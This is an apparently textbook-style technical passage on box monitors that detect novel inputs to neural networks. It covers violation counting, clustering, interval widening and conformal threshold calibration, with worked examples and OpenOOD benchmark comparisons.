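A box monitor rejects an input if even one neuron falls outside its interval, whether it checks 40 neurons or 512. False alarms rise with the number of neurons mainly because of this rule. If the monitor requires several violations before rejecting an input, adding neurons can reduce both false alarms and missed detections, provided that the neurons don't all leave their intervals on the same inputs.

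### A model with independent neurons

Suppose each neuron leaves its interval with probability 0.0004 on a known input, the average for a box around 5,000 vectors, and with probability 0.02 on a novel input. If the neurons are independent, the number of violations has a binomial distribution. A monitor of d neurons that rejects at r or more violations then misses a novel input with probability

Σ C(d, i) 0.02ⁱ 0.98ᵈ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r − 1.

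The false-alarm rate is one minus the same sum with 0.0004 and 0.9996 in place of 0.02 and 0.98.

| Neurons | Violations needed for rejection | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| 512 | 1 | 18.5% | 0.003% |
| 512 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| 512 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| 512 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.001% |

With 512 neurons, a known input causes 0.2 violations on average and a novel one about 10. Flagging an input at its first violation puts the threshold at the low end of this gap. Raising the threshold to three violations removes more than 99% of the false alarms and misses only one novel input in 500. With 40 neurons the averages are 0.016 and 0.8, so a higher threshold would miss most novel inputs.

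A threshold of three violations is a natural choice for 512 neurons. A known input is about ten times as likely as a novel one to have exactly two violations, while a novel input is about five times as likely as a known one to have exactly three.

The 512-neuron monitor with a threshold of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than the 40-neuron box. The earlier result that adding a neuron can only raise false alarms and lower misses holds for a fixed threshold, so there is no contradiction. Neither monitor here is coarser than the other, because the larger one accepts an input with a single violation among the original 40 neurons, and the smaller one accepts an input with three violations elsewhere.

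The gain depends on the extra neurons reacting to novelty. If only 40 of the 512 react, and the rest leave their intervals equally rarely on familiar and novel inputs, a threshold of two gives 1.8% false alarms and 74% misses. A box over only those 40 neurons gives 1.6% false alarms and 45% misses. Counting also suits only novelty that affects many neurons. If a novel input pushes one neuron far outside its interval while the others stay inside theirs, a rule that requires three violations accepts the input, even though a plain box would catch it.

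### When neurons move together

Now suppose the 512 neurons form eight groups of 64, and all neurons in a group always behave identically. The average number of violations is still 0.2 for known inputs and 10 for novel ones, but violations come in batches of 64, so the monitor performs exactly like one with eight neurons. Every threshold from 1 to 64 gives false alarms on 0.3% of known inputs and misses 85% of novel ones. A threshold of 65 requires violations in two groups and misses 99% of novel inputs.

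Real neurons lie between these cases. If ρ is the average correlation between the violations of two neurons, the variance of the count is 1 + (d − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For separating known from novel inputs, d neurons are then worth roughly

d / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example with eight groups, ρ is 63/511 and the formula gives 8. However many neurons the designer adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

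The 3% overlap between two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.03, and even this small ρ makes 512 neurons equivalent to only about 31 independent ones. The formula describes only the spread of the count, and ρ can differ between known and novel inputs. A designer therefore cannot safely compute the threshold from a binomial distribution and has to set it from data.

### Votes, distances and counts

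Some monitors use intervals so narrow that they have to count violations. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues give each neuron an interval of two standard deviations on either side of its mean for the predicted class. A neuron with normally distributed activations falls outside this interval on 4.6% of known inputs, so a monitor that checked 40 independent neurons and rejected an input after a single violation would reject 85% of known inputs. Their monitor instead counts the neurons that are inside their intervals and rejects the input if there are too few.

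They compared the voting monitor with the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues on the same four datasets, again treating some classes as novel. In each experiment they adjusted the voting threshold until both monitors had similar false alarm rates. The voting monitor detected about as many novel inputs as the box monitor or more, and clearly more on CIFAR-10, although it ignores how neurons vary together. Their "false alarm rate" is the share of warnings that are false, so it also depends on how many novel inputs the test contains.

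When their monitor covers several layers, it warns if the vote fails in any one of them, so it applies the first-violation rule to layers. A later version, in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024), counts votes within clustered boxes and sets the threshold so that 90% of held-out known images raise no alarm.

A monitor can also measure how far a value lies outside its interval. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) divides the distance between each neuron's value and the cluster's centre by the box's radius for that neuron, and takes the largest result as the score. A threshold of 1 corresponds roughly to the original box. Raising it to 2 doubles the width of every interval, but one neuron outside its wider interval is still enough to trigger a warning.

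The toy network shows how these scores differ. The table assumes that the network predicts class A for all three inputs.

| Input | Activation vector | Violations | Total distance outside the box | Largest normalised deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.6) | (0.39, 0.495) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.36, 0.54) | 1 | 0.03 | 2 |
| (2, 0.9) | (0.32, 1.14) | 1 | 0.63 | 22 |

Both distance-based scores distinguish the second input, which lies close to the training data, from the third, which lies far away, but the number of violations does not. However, the total distance depends on each neuron's scale. The tenfold rescaling, which leaves the network's function unchanged, multiplies a neuron's contribution to the total distance by ten but does not affect the number of violations or the normalised deviation.

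A numerical score has uses beyond setting a threshold. Lukina and colleagues give the score, as a measure of the monitor's confidence, to a person who labels the rejected inputs. They then use the labels to adjust the threshold for each class. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) also uses a real-valued score when retraining the network, which improves the monitor's detection without reducing the network's accuracy.

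### What a score gives up

A monitor that tolerates two violations among 512 neurons accepts any vector with at least 510 values inside their recorded ranges. The other two neurons can be any of 130,816 possible pairs, and they can take any value. The accepted set is therefore unbounded, so it can't be used to bound the outputs of the network's later layers.

A threshold on the total distance avoids this problem. It accepts the vectors within a fixed distance of the box, and for a single box these vectors form a bounded, convex set. The set accepted by a threshold on the normalised deviation is the simplest to describe, because it is another box.

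All of these scores still depend on the recorded intervals, so they miss some of the same inputs that the box misses. The distant input (10, −4.4) from the toy example lies inside class B's box, so it has no violations and a distance of zero. No threshold on either score can reject it without also rejecting every known input inside the box.

### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

In Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, the method of Yahiaoui and colleagues, the exceedance count of an input x for a class k is the number of violations in whichever of the class's boxes fits best:

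EC(x, k) = min over boxes c of class k of Σᵢ 1[vᵢ(x) outside the interval of box c].

The bracket is 1 if the value is outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The exceedance distance replaces each 1 with the distance from the value to the nearest end of the interval. Both scores are zero if at least one box of the class contains the vector.

The simple version uses only the class that the network predicts. A weighted version averages the scores of all classes, using the network's predicted probabilities p(k | x) as weights:

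score(x) = Σₖ p(k | x) · EC(x, k).

For instance, if an input has 3 violations for a class with probability 0.6 and 30 for a class with probability 0.4, the simple score is 3 and the weighted score is 13.8. With the same violations but probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weighted score is only about 3.3. Weighting raises the score when the network is unsure and the input does not fit the competing classes.

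The method was designed for image networks with convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Each set produces a channel, a grid with one value per position. Monitoring every position would require a huge number of intervals and make the monitor sensitive to small shifts of the image. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead summarize each channel with three numbers: its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where the value before ReLU is positive. They also use the features from the layer before the output. They divide each vector of minima, maxima or these features by its length, which removes differences in overall magnitude.

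Counting violations is essential because the boxes are small. With about 70 boxes per class on CIFAR-10, each box contains about 71 of the class's 5,000 training vectors. The formula 2d/(n + 1) then gives about 14 violations for a known input in the 512-feature layer before the output alone. For ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the method makes about 36 boxes of 36 vectors for a class of 1,300 images, which gives about 110 violations across 2,048 features. These are rough estimates, since clustering changes which vectors share a box, but a first-violation rule would clearly reject almost every known input.

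Computing the scores takes little time. On CIFAR-100, building the monitor took 60 seconds, including 46 to run the network. Processing the whole test set took 4.8 seconds, including 0.8 to compute the scores.

### The benchmark and its error rates

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the method on *OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark suite by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024). All detectors use the same trained networks, ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-10, the far-novel images come from MNIST, street-view house numbers, textures and scenes, and the near-novel images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with the CIFAR data.

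For ImageNet-1K, the near-novel images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, a manually curated set of 5,879 images. With 1,000 known classes, it is difficult to judge by content which datasets are near, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near novelty on ImageNet-1K is therefore harder to detect partly by definition.

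The main error measure is FPR95. *OpenOOD* version 1.5 counts novel inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when 5% of novel inputs are missed. In the original *OpenOOD* paper, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The table gives this false-alarm rate for the boxes, the nearest-neighbour detector and a simpler one that uses only the network's highest class probability.

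| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance count | 20.0% | 34.2% | 41.4% | 60.7% | 34.8% | 71.9% |
| Exceedance distance | 17.6% | 34.1% | 42.5% | 60.6% | 36.8% | 73.8% |
| Count, weighted by class | 20.1% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 58.2% | 22.4% | 66.2% |
| Distance, weighted by class | 18.0% | 34.0% | 43.5% | 57.3% | 22.7% | 68.0% |
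| Nearest neighbours | 24.3% | 34.0% | 53.7% | 61.2% | 34.1% | 70.9% |
| Highest class probability | 31.7% | 48.2% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 51.5% | 65.7% |

On far novelty, boxes raise fewer false alarms than either rival on both CIFAR datasets. The weighted versions also beat both rivals on ImageNet-1K, but SCALE, a method that adjusts the network's activations before computing confidence, has a false-alarm rate of only 16.5% there.

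The results for near novelty are much weaker. To catch 95% of near-novel images on ImageNet-1K, the weighted count must reject about two thirds of known images, an average of 77.2% for SSB-hard and 55.1% for NINCO. The highest class probability, which needs no boxes, rejects slightly fewer known images at the same detection rate and also does better on CIFAR-100. SCALE still rejects 59.8% of known ImageNet-1K images.

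Counts and distances perform almost equally well, so the size of a violation seems to add little once a monitor combines hundreds of quantities. Weighting by class probability has a larger effect on ImageNet-1K, where it cuts the count's false alarms on far novelty from 34.8% to 22.4%. Some of this gain comes from the network's own uncertainty rather than the geometry of the boxes. On CIFAR-10, where the network is usually confident, weighting changes almost nothing.

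Results on near novelty are somewhat better with two transformers, which have a different architecture. With these networks, the weighted count rejects 62.5% and 60.1% of known ImageNet-1K images. Results can also vary widely between training runs. For MNIST images shown to the three CIFAR-100 networks, the unweighted count had an average FPR95 of 38.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points.

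A designer who can tolerate only 5% false alarms needs to know the miss rate at that level. We can estimate it from the AUROC if we assume that known and novel inputs each have normally distributed scores, with the same spread. The weighted count would then miss about 27% of far-novel and 41% of near-novel images on CIFAR-10, 47% and 68% on CIFAR-100, and 24% and 70% on ImageNet-1K. Under this assumption, the false-alarm rates at 5% misses should equal these estimates. The measured rates are 2 to 9 points lower, so the assumption is only approximately right.

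### Calibration on held-out known inputs

In a benchmark, researchers can choose the threshold after testing, using the novel test images, but a monitor in use needs one beforehand. The designer can set it from known inputs alone, using a procedure from conformal prediction that extends the ranking argument for a single neuron's interval to any score.

Suppose the designer has 999 known inputs that were not used to train the network, build the boxes or choose the score, and wants at most 1% false alarms. The designer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes the 990th as the threshold. The monitor rejects a new input only if its score is above the threshold. If the new score and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The monitor rejects the new input only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of at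 most 10/1,000, or 1%.

With m held-out inputs and a target of α, the threshold is the score with rank (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. A 1% target requires at least 99 inputs, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score.

The number of neurons does not appear in this calculation. A box over 512 neurons needs about 102,000 vectors to guarantee an average false-alarm rate of 1%, because the data must fix 1,024 limits. Calibration fixes only one number, so 99 inputs are enough even if the boxes are poor.

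The "+ 1" matters for small samples. With 50 inputs and a 5% target, the correct threshold is the 49th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2/51, or 3.9%. The ordinary 95% quantile is the 48th smallest score, which allows a rate of up to 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a system that detects failures in robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

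The 1% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a continuous score and 999 inputs, the actual rate has a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, and about one calibration set in twenty gives a rate above 1.6%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses this distribution to find a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the designer would use the 995th score instead of the 990th, which lowers the average rate to 0.5%.

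Many inputs have the same violation count, which limits how closely the threshold can match the permitted false-alarm rate. In the independent model with 512 neurons, the 990th of 999 scores is almost always two violations, so the monitor rejects inputs with three or more. The false-alarm rate is then 0.12%, well below the permitted 1%, and the monitor misses some inputs it could have detected at the 1% rate. A distance score produces fewer ties, so its false-alarm rate can come closer to 1%.

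The guarantee also averages over classes. If one of ten equally common classes has a 10% false-alarm rate and the others have no false alarms, the overall rate is still 1%. To control the rate for each class, the designer has to calibrate each one separately on its own inputs, with at least 99 per class for a 1% target.

### What calibration cannot guarantee

Calibration limits false alarms but does not limit misses. A monitor that gave every input a random score would pass calibration with 1% false alarms, yet miss 99% of the inputs it should flag. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a novelty score for a robot's internal predictions on held-out data, and states that the resulting guarantee applies only to familiar data. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) treats such a monitor as a statistical test and notes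 that controlling its false alarms often reduces its power to detect novelty.

High dimensions remain a problem even after calibration. If extra neurons make the scores of known inputs more variable without separating them from the scores of novel inputs, the threshold must rise to keep false alarms at 1%, so the monitor misses more novel inputs.

The guarantee also fails if known inputs change after calibration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the guarantee distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free. For example, blurred photographs of familiar objects may score higher than the clean ones in the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues include a test in which blurred, restyled or newly collected images of known classes still count as known, and report that all current detectors have considerable difficulty with it.

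Data that arrive over time cause a related problem, because successive video frames resemble each other and are not exchangeable with frames from other recordings. Even if the rate per frame were correct, 1% false alarms at 30 frames per second would average 18 false warnings per minute. *Robot-WATCHDOG* therefore calibrates on whole episodes. It computes the largest deviation in each normal episode and takes a quantile of these values, so its target is the share of normal episodes with a false alarm.

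*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, Gibbs and Candès's method of adjusting the threshold as new results come in. Over long periods it achieves the intended error frequency without any assumption about the data. This works for predictions whose outcomes later become known, but a novelty monitor usually gets no feedback on whether a rejected input was really novel. If it counted every rejection as a false alarm, a long run of novel inputs would raise the threshold until the monitor accepted 99% of them. Adjusting the threshold safely requires someone to label at least some rejected inputs, as in the system of Lukina and colleagues.

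### Tuning on the test novelties

Calibration sets the threshold, but the designer still has to choose the score, the layers and the number of boxes. If the designer compares the options on the same novel inputs later used for testing, the chosen monitor will look better than it is. Suppose 20 settings are equally good on average, but their miss rates on any one novel dataset vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of the 20 will look about 5.6 points better than average on the dataset used to choose it, but this advantage will disappear on the next dataset.

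Zhang and colleagues found that earlier studies had often tuned detectors on test data. Their suite provides separate validation images whose categories do not occur in the tests: 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR datasets, and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. But other images from these two collections appear in the tests, so tuning can still favour detectors that suit the collections' general style.

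Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune on these validation images, because they found most settings made little difference. But they compared different monitored layers on the benchmark's test datasets before choosing a default. This could have made their results too optimistic, though the default did not have the best far-novelty scores on either CIFAR dataset.

A detector that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another, even without such tuning. To catch 95% of far-novel images, ASH, which changes a network's activations at runtime, has to reject 19.5% of known images on ImageNet-1K and 79.0% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that was best on every dataset, so a designer should test the final monitor on at least one kind of novelty that was not used in any earlier choice.

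## Dividing the data into several boxes and enlarging them

Violation counts and distances depend on where the boxes lie, and the designer can adjust the boxes. Using one box for each cluster of a class's vectors makes the monitor finer than using a single box for the whole class, while widening the boxes' intervals makes it coarser.

### Several boxes for one class

Wu and colleagues give an example with two monitored neurons. The network correctly assigns four training inputs to class 1, and their activation vectors are (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It wrongly assigns two inputs of class 2 to class 1, and their vectors are (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the vectors of the four correctly classified inputs also contains those of the two misclassified inputs. Separate boxes around the lower pair and the upper pair exclude both misclassified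 inputs and together have about 5% of the single box's area.

Their monitor also stores a box around the wrong vectors. It accepts an input if its vector lies only in a box of correct vectors, rejects it if the vector lies in no such box, and returns "uncertain" if the vector lies in boxes of both kinds. With the single box, the monitor would return "uncertain" for a vector at (0.3, 0.3), but with two boxes it rejects the input. Many uncertain results mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network mixes up the classes.

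The number of clusters can range from one to the number of training vectors. One cluster gives the global box of the class. If every vector has its own cluster, each box is a single point and the monitor rejects practically every new input. For any division between these extremes, each cluster's box lies within the global box. The monitor is therefore finer than the global box, and its false-alarm rate cannot be lower nor its miss rate higher.

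However, two divisions of the data need not be comparable in coarseness. Hierarchical clustering reduces the number of clusters by merging two at a time, and the box around the merged cluster contains both old boxes, so fewer clusters always mean a coarser monitor. K-means can reassign any vector when the number of clusters changes, so the new boxes may extend beyond the old ones.

### K-means and the threshold τ

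K-means divides vectors into k clusters so as to make the inertia small. The inertia is the sum of the squared distances from each vector to the mean of its cluster. The algorithm needs k in advance, so Henzinger and colleagues start with one cluster and keep adding one until the relative improvement is too small. They stop at k clusters if

1 − inertia(k + 1) / inertia(k) < τ.

A small τ therefore gives many small boxes, and τ = 1 normally gives a single box. The five points that Wu and colleagues use to illustrate their coverage measure can serve as an example. Three are on the left, at (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and two are on the right, at (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2).

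| Clusters | Lowest possible inertia | Reduction from adding one more cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.072 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 0.218 | 49.6% |
| 3 | 0.110 | 77.3% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | – |

With τ = 0.5, the rule stops at two clusters. With τ = 0.4, it continues past the weak improvement from two to three clusters. The later improvements are larger, so it doesn't stop until each point has its own cluster. Real classes have far more vectors, so the reductions are usually smoother, but a small change in τ can still have a large effect on the number of boxes.

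The rule's behaviour also depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose the vectors of a class form one normally distributed cloud with the same spread in r directions. The best division into two clusters cuts the cloud through its centre. This reduces the variance in one direction by 2/π, or 64%, and leaves the other directions unchanged, so the inertia falls by 64%/r. That is 16% for four directions and 1.6% for forty. At τ = 0.07, the value Henzinger and colleagues used for three of their four datasets, the rule divides such a cloud only if it has nine directions or fewer. Clearly separated groups can still produce a large reduction in any number of dimensions.

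### The statistical price of small clusters

Each cluster has fewer vectors than the whole class, so its box has less extreme limits. The table applies the false-alarm formula for independent neurons to a class with 5,000 vectors, divided into clusters of equal size. It does not account for known inputs that fall outside their own cluster's box but inside another one.

| Clusters | Vectors per cluster | 40 neurons | 512 neurons |
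|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 3.1% | 34% |
| 10 | 500 | 15% | 87% |
| 70 | about 71 | 68% | nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Overlap between boxes and any dependence between neurons reduce the real rates. The formula also assumes that a new vector is exchangeable with those in its cluster. This holds if the designer fixes the cluster boundaries using separate data, but only approximately if the same vectors determine both the boundaries and the boxes.

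Dividing a class into several boxes is worthwhile if the class consists of several groups. Suppose that some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without, and that the two groups have separate intervals at 20 neurons. A single global box accepts all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of these intervals, although only two of them occur. Two boxes exclude the other combinations, and each box still has thousands of vectors if both styles are common. But if the class is a single cloud, dividing it mainly leaves fewer vectors to support each box and excludes corners of the cloud.

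### Measuring coarseness by clustering coverage

Clustering coverage is the share of the global box's cells that the cluster boxes touch. It shows how much blank space a division has removed. Wu and colleagues leave out any neuron that has the same value for all the vectors, because the global box has no width in that neuron's dimension.

For the five points above, the cells are 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The box around the three points on the left, [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0], touches one column and four rows. The box around the other two points, [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], touches three columns and one row. Together they touch 7 of the 25 cells, so the coverage is 0.28.

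A class of 6,000 vectors on 40 neurons has 6,000 cells along each side and 6,000⁴⁰ in total, or about 10¹⁵¹, but the coverage can be bounded without listing them. The number of cells a box touches is the product of the numbers of cells it touches along each side. Adding these products for all boxes gives an upper bound, and subtracting the overlap of each pair of boxes from that sum gives a lower bound. In the MNIST experiments of Wu and colleagues, these bounds differed by less than 0.1% for the output layer.

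They found that coverage hardly changed when τ was close to 0 or 1, and that it varied mostly in between. Their binary search finds the ends of this middle range. For each end, it repeatedly halves an interval containing that end by comparing the coverage at the midpoint with the coverage at τ = 0 or τ = 1. The designer then tries values of τ within the range.

This search works less well when the monitor has many neurons. A cluster box that spans half of every interval covers 0.1% of a 10-dimensional global box, but only about 10⁻¹² of a 40-dimensional one. Spanning 60% of every interval raises the 40-dimensional coverage to about 10⁻⁹, but the difference is still smaller than an ordinary search tolerance. With 512 neurons, even a box that spans 90% of every interval covers only about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of the global box.

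Taking the d-th root of a single box's coverage solves the problem of scale because it recovers the typical share of an interval, which is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9 in these examples. However, the root still measures only volume, which does not determine how many novel inputs the monitor misses.

### 480 monitors on MNIST

To see how τ affects the errors, Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ from 1 to 0.01. The network classified 99.24% of the MNIST test images correctly. They tested the monitors on 10,000 of these images as known inputs and 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as novel inputs.

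In the detailed results for the output layer, the number of known images the monitors accepted changed only when τ was very small, usually below 0.1. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many novel images, and smaller boxes could greatly reduce these misses. Wu and colleagues conclude that the boxes were too coarse at most values of τ. Clothing looks very little like handwritten digits, so these novel images should have been relatively easy to detect.

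The output layer has only ten neurons, one for each digit, which helps explain why the designer could divide the data so finely without raising many false alarms. For a class of 6,000 vectors, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.3% with one cluster and 3.3% with ten equal clusters. With 40 neurons, ten clusters would raise the bound to 13%, so the result that values below 0.1 are safe to try may not hold for a wider layer.

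Changing τ did not affect the monitor's performance for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, but it had a considerable effect for other digits. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing τ separately for each class and layer, and report higher F1 scores than with one value for all classes. The F1 score combines the precision of the warnings with the share of novel inputs detected. Some improvement is inevitable if the designer chooses both the single value and the separate values on the test images, since using the same τ everywhere is one of the options, so the gain has to be confirmed on new data.

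They suggest lowering τ until the uncertain answers disappear, then checking whether lowering it further reduces the number of known inputs accepted. If detections rise while acceptances of known inputs fall, the boxes can't separate the two populations, and the designer should consider another shape or examine the network. But uncertain answers can also disappear because some clusters contain only one vector, which makes their boxes useless for recognizing new inputs.

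### How the number of clusters affects a violation count

Yahiaoui and colleagues (2026) tested different numbers of clusters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a violation count instead of a first-violation rule. On CIFAR-10, more clusters improved the AUROC for both near and far novelty when they used complete linkage. On CIFAR-100, more clusters slightly reduced the AUROC for near novelty.

The difference probably arises because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The default number of clusters is the square root of the number of vectors, rounded down, which gives 22 clusters of about 23 vectors per class on CIFAR-100. By the violation formula, a known input would then violate about 43 limits of its box across 512 features, compared with about 14 on CIFAR-10. Limits set by so few vectors are noisy, and this noise matters most for near-novel inputs because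 they cause few more violations than known inputs do.

The results also depend on how the algorithm forms the clusters. Hierarchical clustering begins with every vector on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The linkage defines how far apart two clusters are:

| Linkage | Distance between two clusters | Effect of adding clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Between their nearest vectors | Little change |
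| Average | Mean over all pairs of vectors | Usually between the other two |
| Complete | Between their farthest vectors | Improved results on CIFAR-10, slightly worse for near novelty on CIFAR-100 |

Complete linkage suits boxes because it limits their size. If it never merges clusters whose farthest vectors are more than a distance D apart, no side of a box can be longer than D. Single linkage limits only the gaps between neighbours, so a chain of 100 vectors with gaps of 0.1 can form one cluster 9.9 units long. Adding more clusters may split off a few stray vectors and leave the long box nearly unchanged, which explains why the results hardly varied.

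K-means did worse than complete linkage. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to Euclidean distances becoming less informative in high dimensions. For 512 independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, for example, the distance between two random vectors averages 32, with a standard deviation of only 1. Most pairs of vectors are therefore almost equally far apart. But this effect also makes complete linkage less reliable, so it may not fully explain the difference.

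Another likely cause is that k-means minimises inertia, the sum of squared distances from vectors to their cluster centres, rather than the size of the boxes. Suppose one cluster contains a stray vector 5 units from its centre, and another is a cloud of 1,000 vectors with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Giving the stray vector its own cluster would reduce the inertia by about 25, while dividing the cloud would reduce it by about 640. K-means therefore divides the cloud and leaves the stray vector in its original cluster, where it can stretch several sides of the box.

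To keep the clustering manageable, Yahiaoui and colleagues group images by the share of positions at which each channel is active, then build boxes over a larger set of measurements. Complete linkage therefore limits a box's sides only along the measurements used for grouping. The choice of clustering features made little difference in their tests. Four options gave AUROCs within 0.4 percentage points of each other on CIFAR-10. For near novelty on CIFAR-100, clustering on the features before the output gave 78.8%, compared with 77.5% for the default.

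### Widening every interval

The designer can also resize a box after building it. Widening it by 10% means making every interval 10% longer while keeping its midpoint fixed. For d neurons, this multiplies the volume by 1.1ᵈ, which is about 45 for 40 neurons and about 10²¹ for 512.

The effect on the errors is much smaller. Suppose 512 neurons have independent, normally distributed values and the box contains 5,000 vectors. Widening the box by 10% moves its limits from about 3.7 to 4.1 standard deviations from the mean and reduces the false-alarm rate from 18.5% to about 5%. If some novel inputs give one neuron values centred 4 standard deviations from the mean, the share of these inputs that the neuron detects falls from about 62% to 47%.

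Small clusters need more widening. If each box contains only 500 vectors, widening it by 10% reduces the false-alarm rate from 87% to about 58%, and reaching 5% requires widening it by about 40%. These figures assume a normal distribution, whose tails fall off very quickly. If the probability of exceeding a limit is instead inversely proportional to the square of the limit's distance from the mean, widening by 10% removes only 17% of the violations.

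Enlarging intervals by a fixed percentage also helps least where the recorded interval is shortest. If a ReLU neuron was off for every vector in a cluster, its interval is [0, 0], and widening it by any percentage leaves it unchanged. A new input that activates this neuron even slightly causes a violation. Wu and colleagues observed that such intervals are common in small clusters. Adding a fixed margin to both limits avoids this problem, but the designer must then choose a margin that suits each neuron's scale.

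### Choosing how much to widen

Henzinger and colleagues calculated the effect of every enlargement factor at once. For each test vector outside the boxes, they drew a line from a box's centre to the vector and compared the vector's distance from the centre with the border's distance along that line. If the vector was 9% farther out than the border, the box had to be enlarged by a factor of 0.09 to include it. They could then plot both errors against the size of the boxes without rebuilding the monitor.

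They did this on MNIST with five known digits and five novel ones. At an enlargement factor of 0.09, which multiplies the volume of a 40-neuron box by 31, the monitor raised no false alarms on the test images. This is strong evidence of a low false-alarm rate, even though the same images determined the factor. The MNIST test set contains about 5,000 images of five digits, and choosing the smallest factor that includes them all is equivalent to calibrating with the highest score. If new images are exchangeable with these, a new one falls outside with an average probability of about 1 in 5,000. Whether the monitor still detects enough novel inputs depends on the kind of novelty, and this experiment tested only unseen digits.

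Henzinger and colleagues made the monitor coarser for German traffic signs, where data per class were scarce. They widened the boxes by 10% and raised τ from 0.07 to 0.3. A higher τ produces fewer clusters, so each box has more vectors.

Lukina and colleagues instead adjust the enlargement while the monitor is running. Each class begins with a threshold of 1 on the largest normalised deviation, so a threshold of 1.3 corresponds roughly to a 30% enlargement. When a person reports that a warning was false, and fewer than 90% of the monitor's warnings have been correct, the threshold d* changes to

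d* + (d − d*) · s*/s,

where d is the deviation that caused the warning, s is the number of labelled samples collected for the class, and s* is a fixed target number. If d* = 1, d = 1.6 and s is twice s*, the new threshold is 1.3. As more samples accumulate, a single false warning has less influence. While s is still below s*, however, the formula raises the threshold beyond the deviation that caused the warning. With half the target number of samples, for instance, it would rise to 2.2.

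They compared this monitor with fixed boxes on a stream of images in which about half the classes were initially unknown. Both monitors had the same limit on how many labels they could request, and the network learned new classes as the labels arrived. EMNIST, one of the datasets, contains handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. The table gives the average share of warnings that were correct.

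| Dataset | Adjustable threshold | Fixed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% |
| German traffic signs | 67% | 70% |
| EMNIST | 81% | 71% |

The adjustable monitor did better on four of the five datasets. A separate test on MNIST confirmed that changing the threshold over time contributed to the gain. These percentages do not measure how many novel images the monitors missed, and a monitor can raise its share of correct warnings by warning only in obvious cases. On EMNIST, the network learned 42 of the 47 classes with the adjustable monitor and all 47 with the fixed boxes.

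A designer can also derive the enlargement from the network's weights, using the method of Cheng to calculate how far a small input change can move each neuron. The designer then builds the box around these limits instead of the recorded values. In the toy network, changing a and b by up to 0.1 each changes neuron 1 by at most 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and neuron 2 by at most 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the box for class A grows from [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] to [0.20, 0.62] × [0.36, 0.60].

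This box accepts the input (0.6, 0.6), whose vector is (0.36, 0.54). The original box rejected this input, although it is only 0.1 away from a training input. The new box still rejects (2, 0.9), whose value at neuron 2 is 1.14. The first interval has roughly doubled in length and the second has quadrupled. A uniform enlargement would have to double both intervals to accept (0.6, 0.6), and it would still not guarantee that the monitor accepts every input within 0.1 of a training input.

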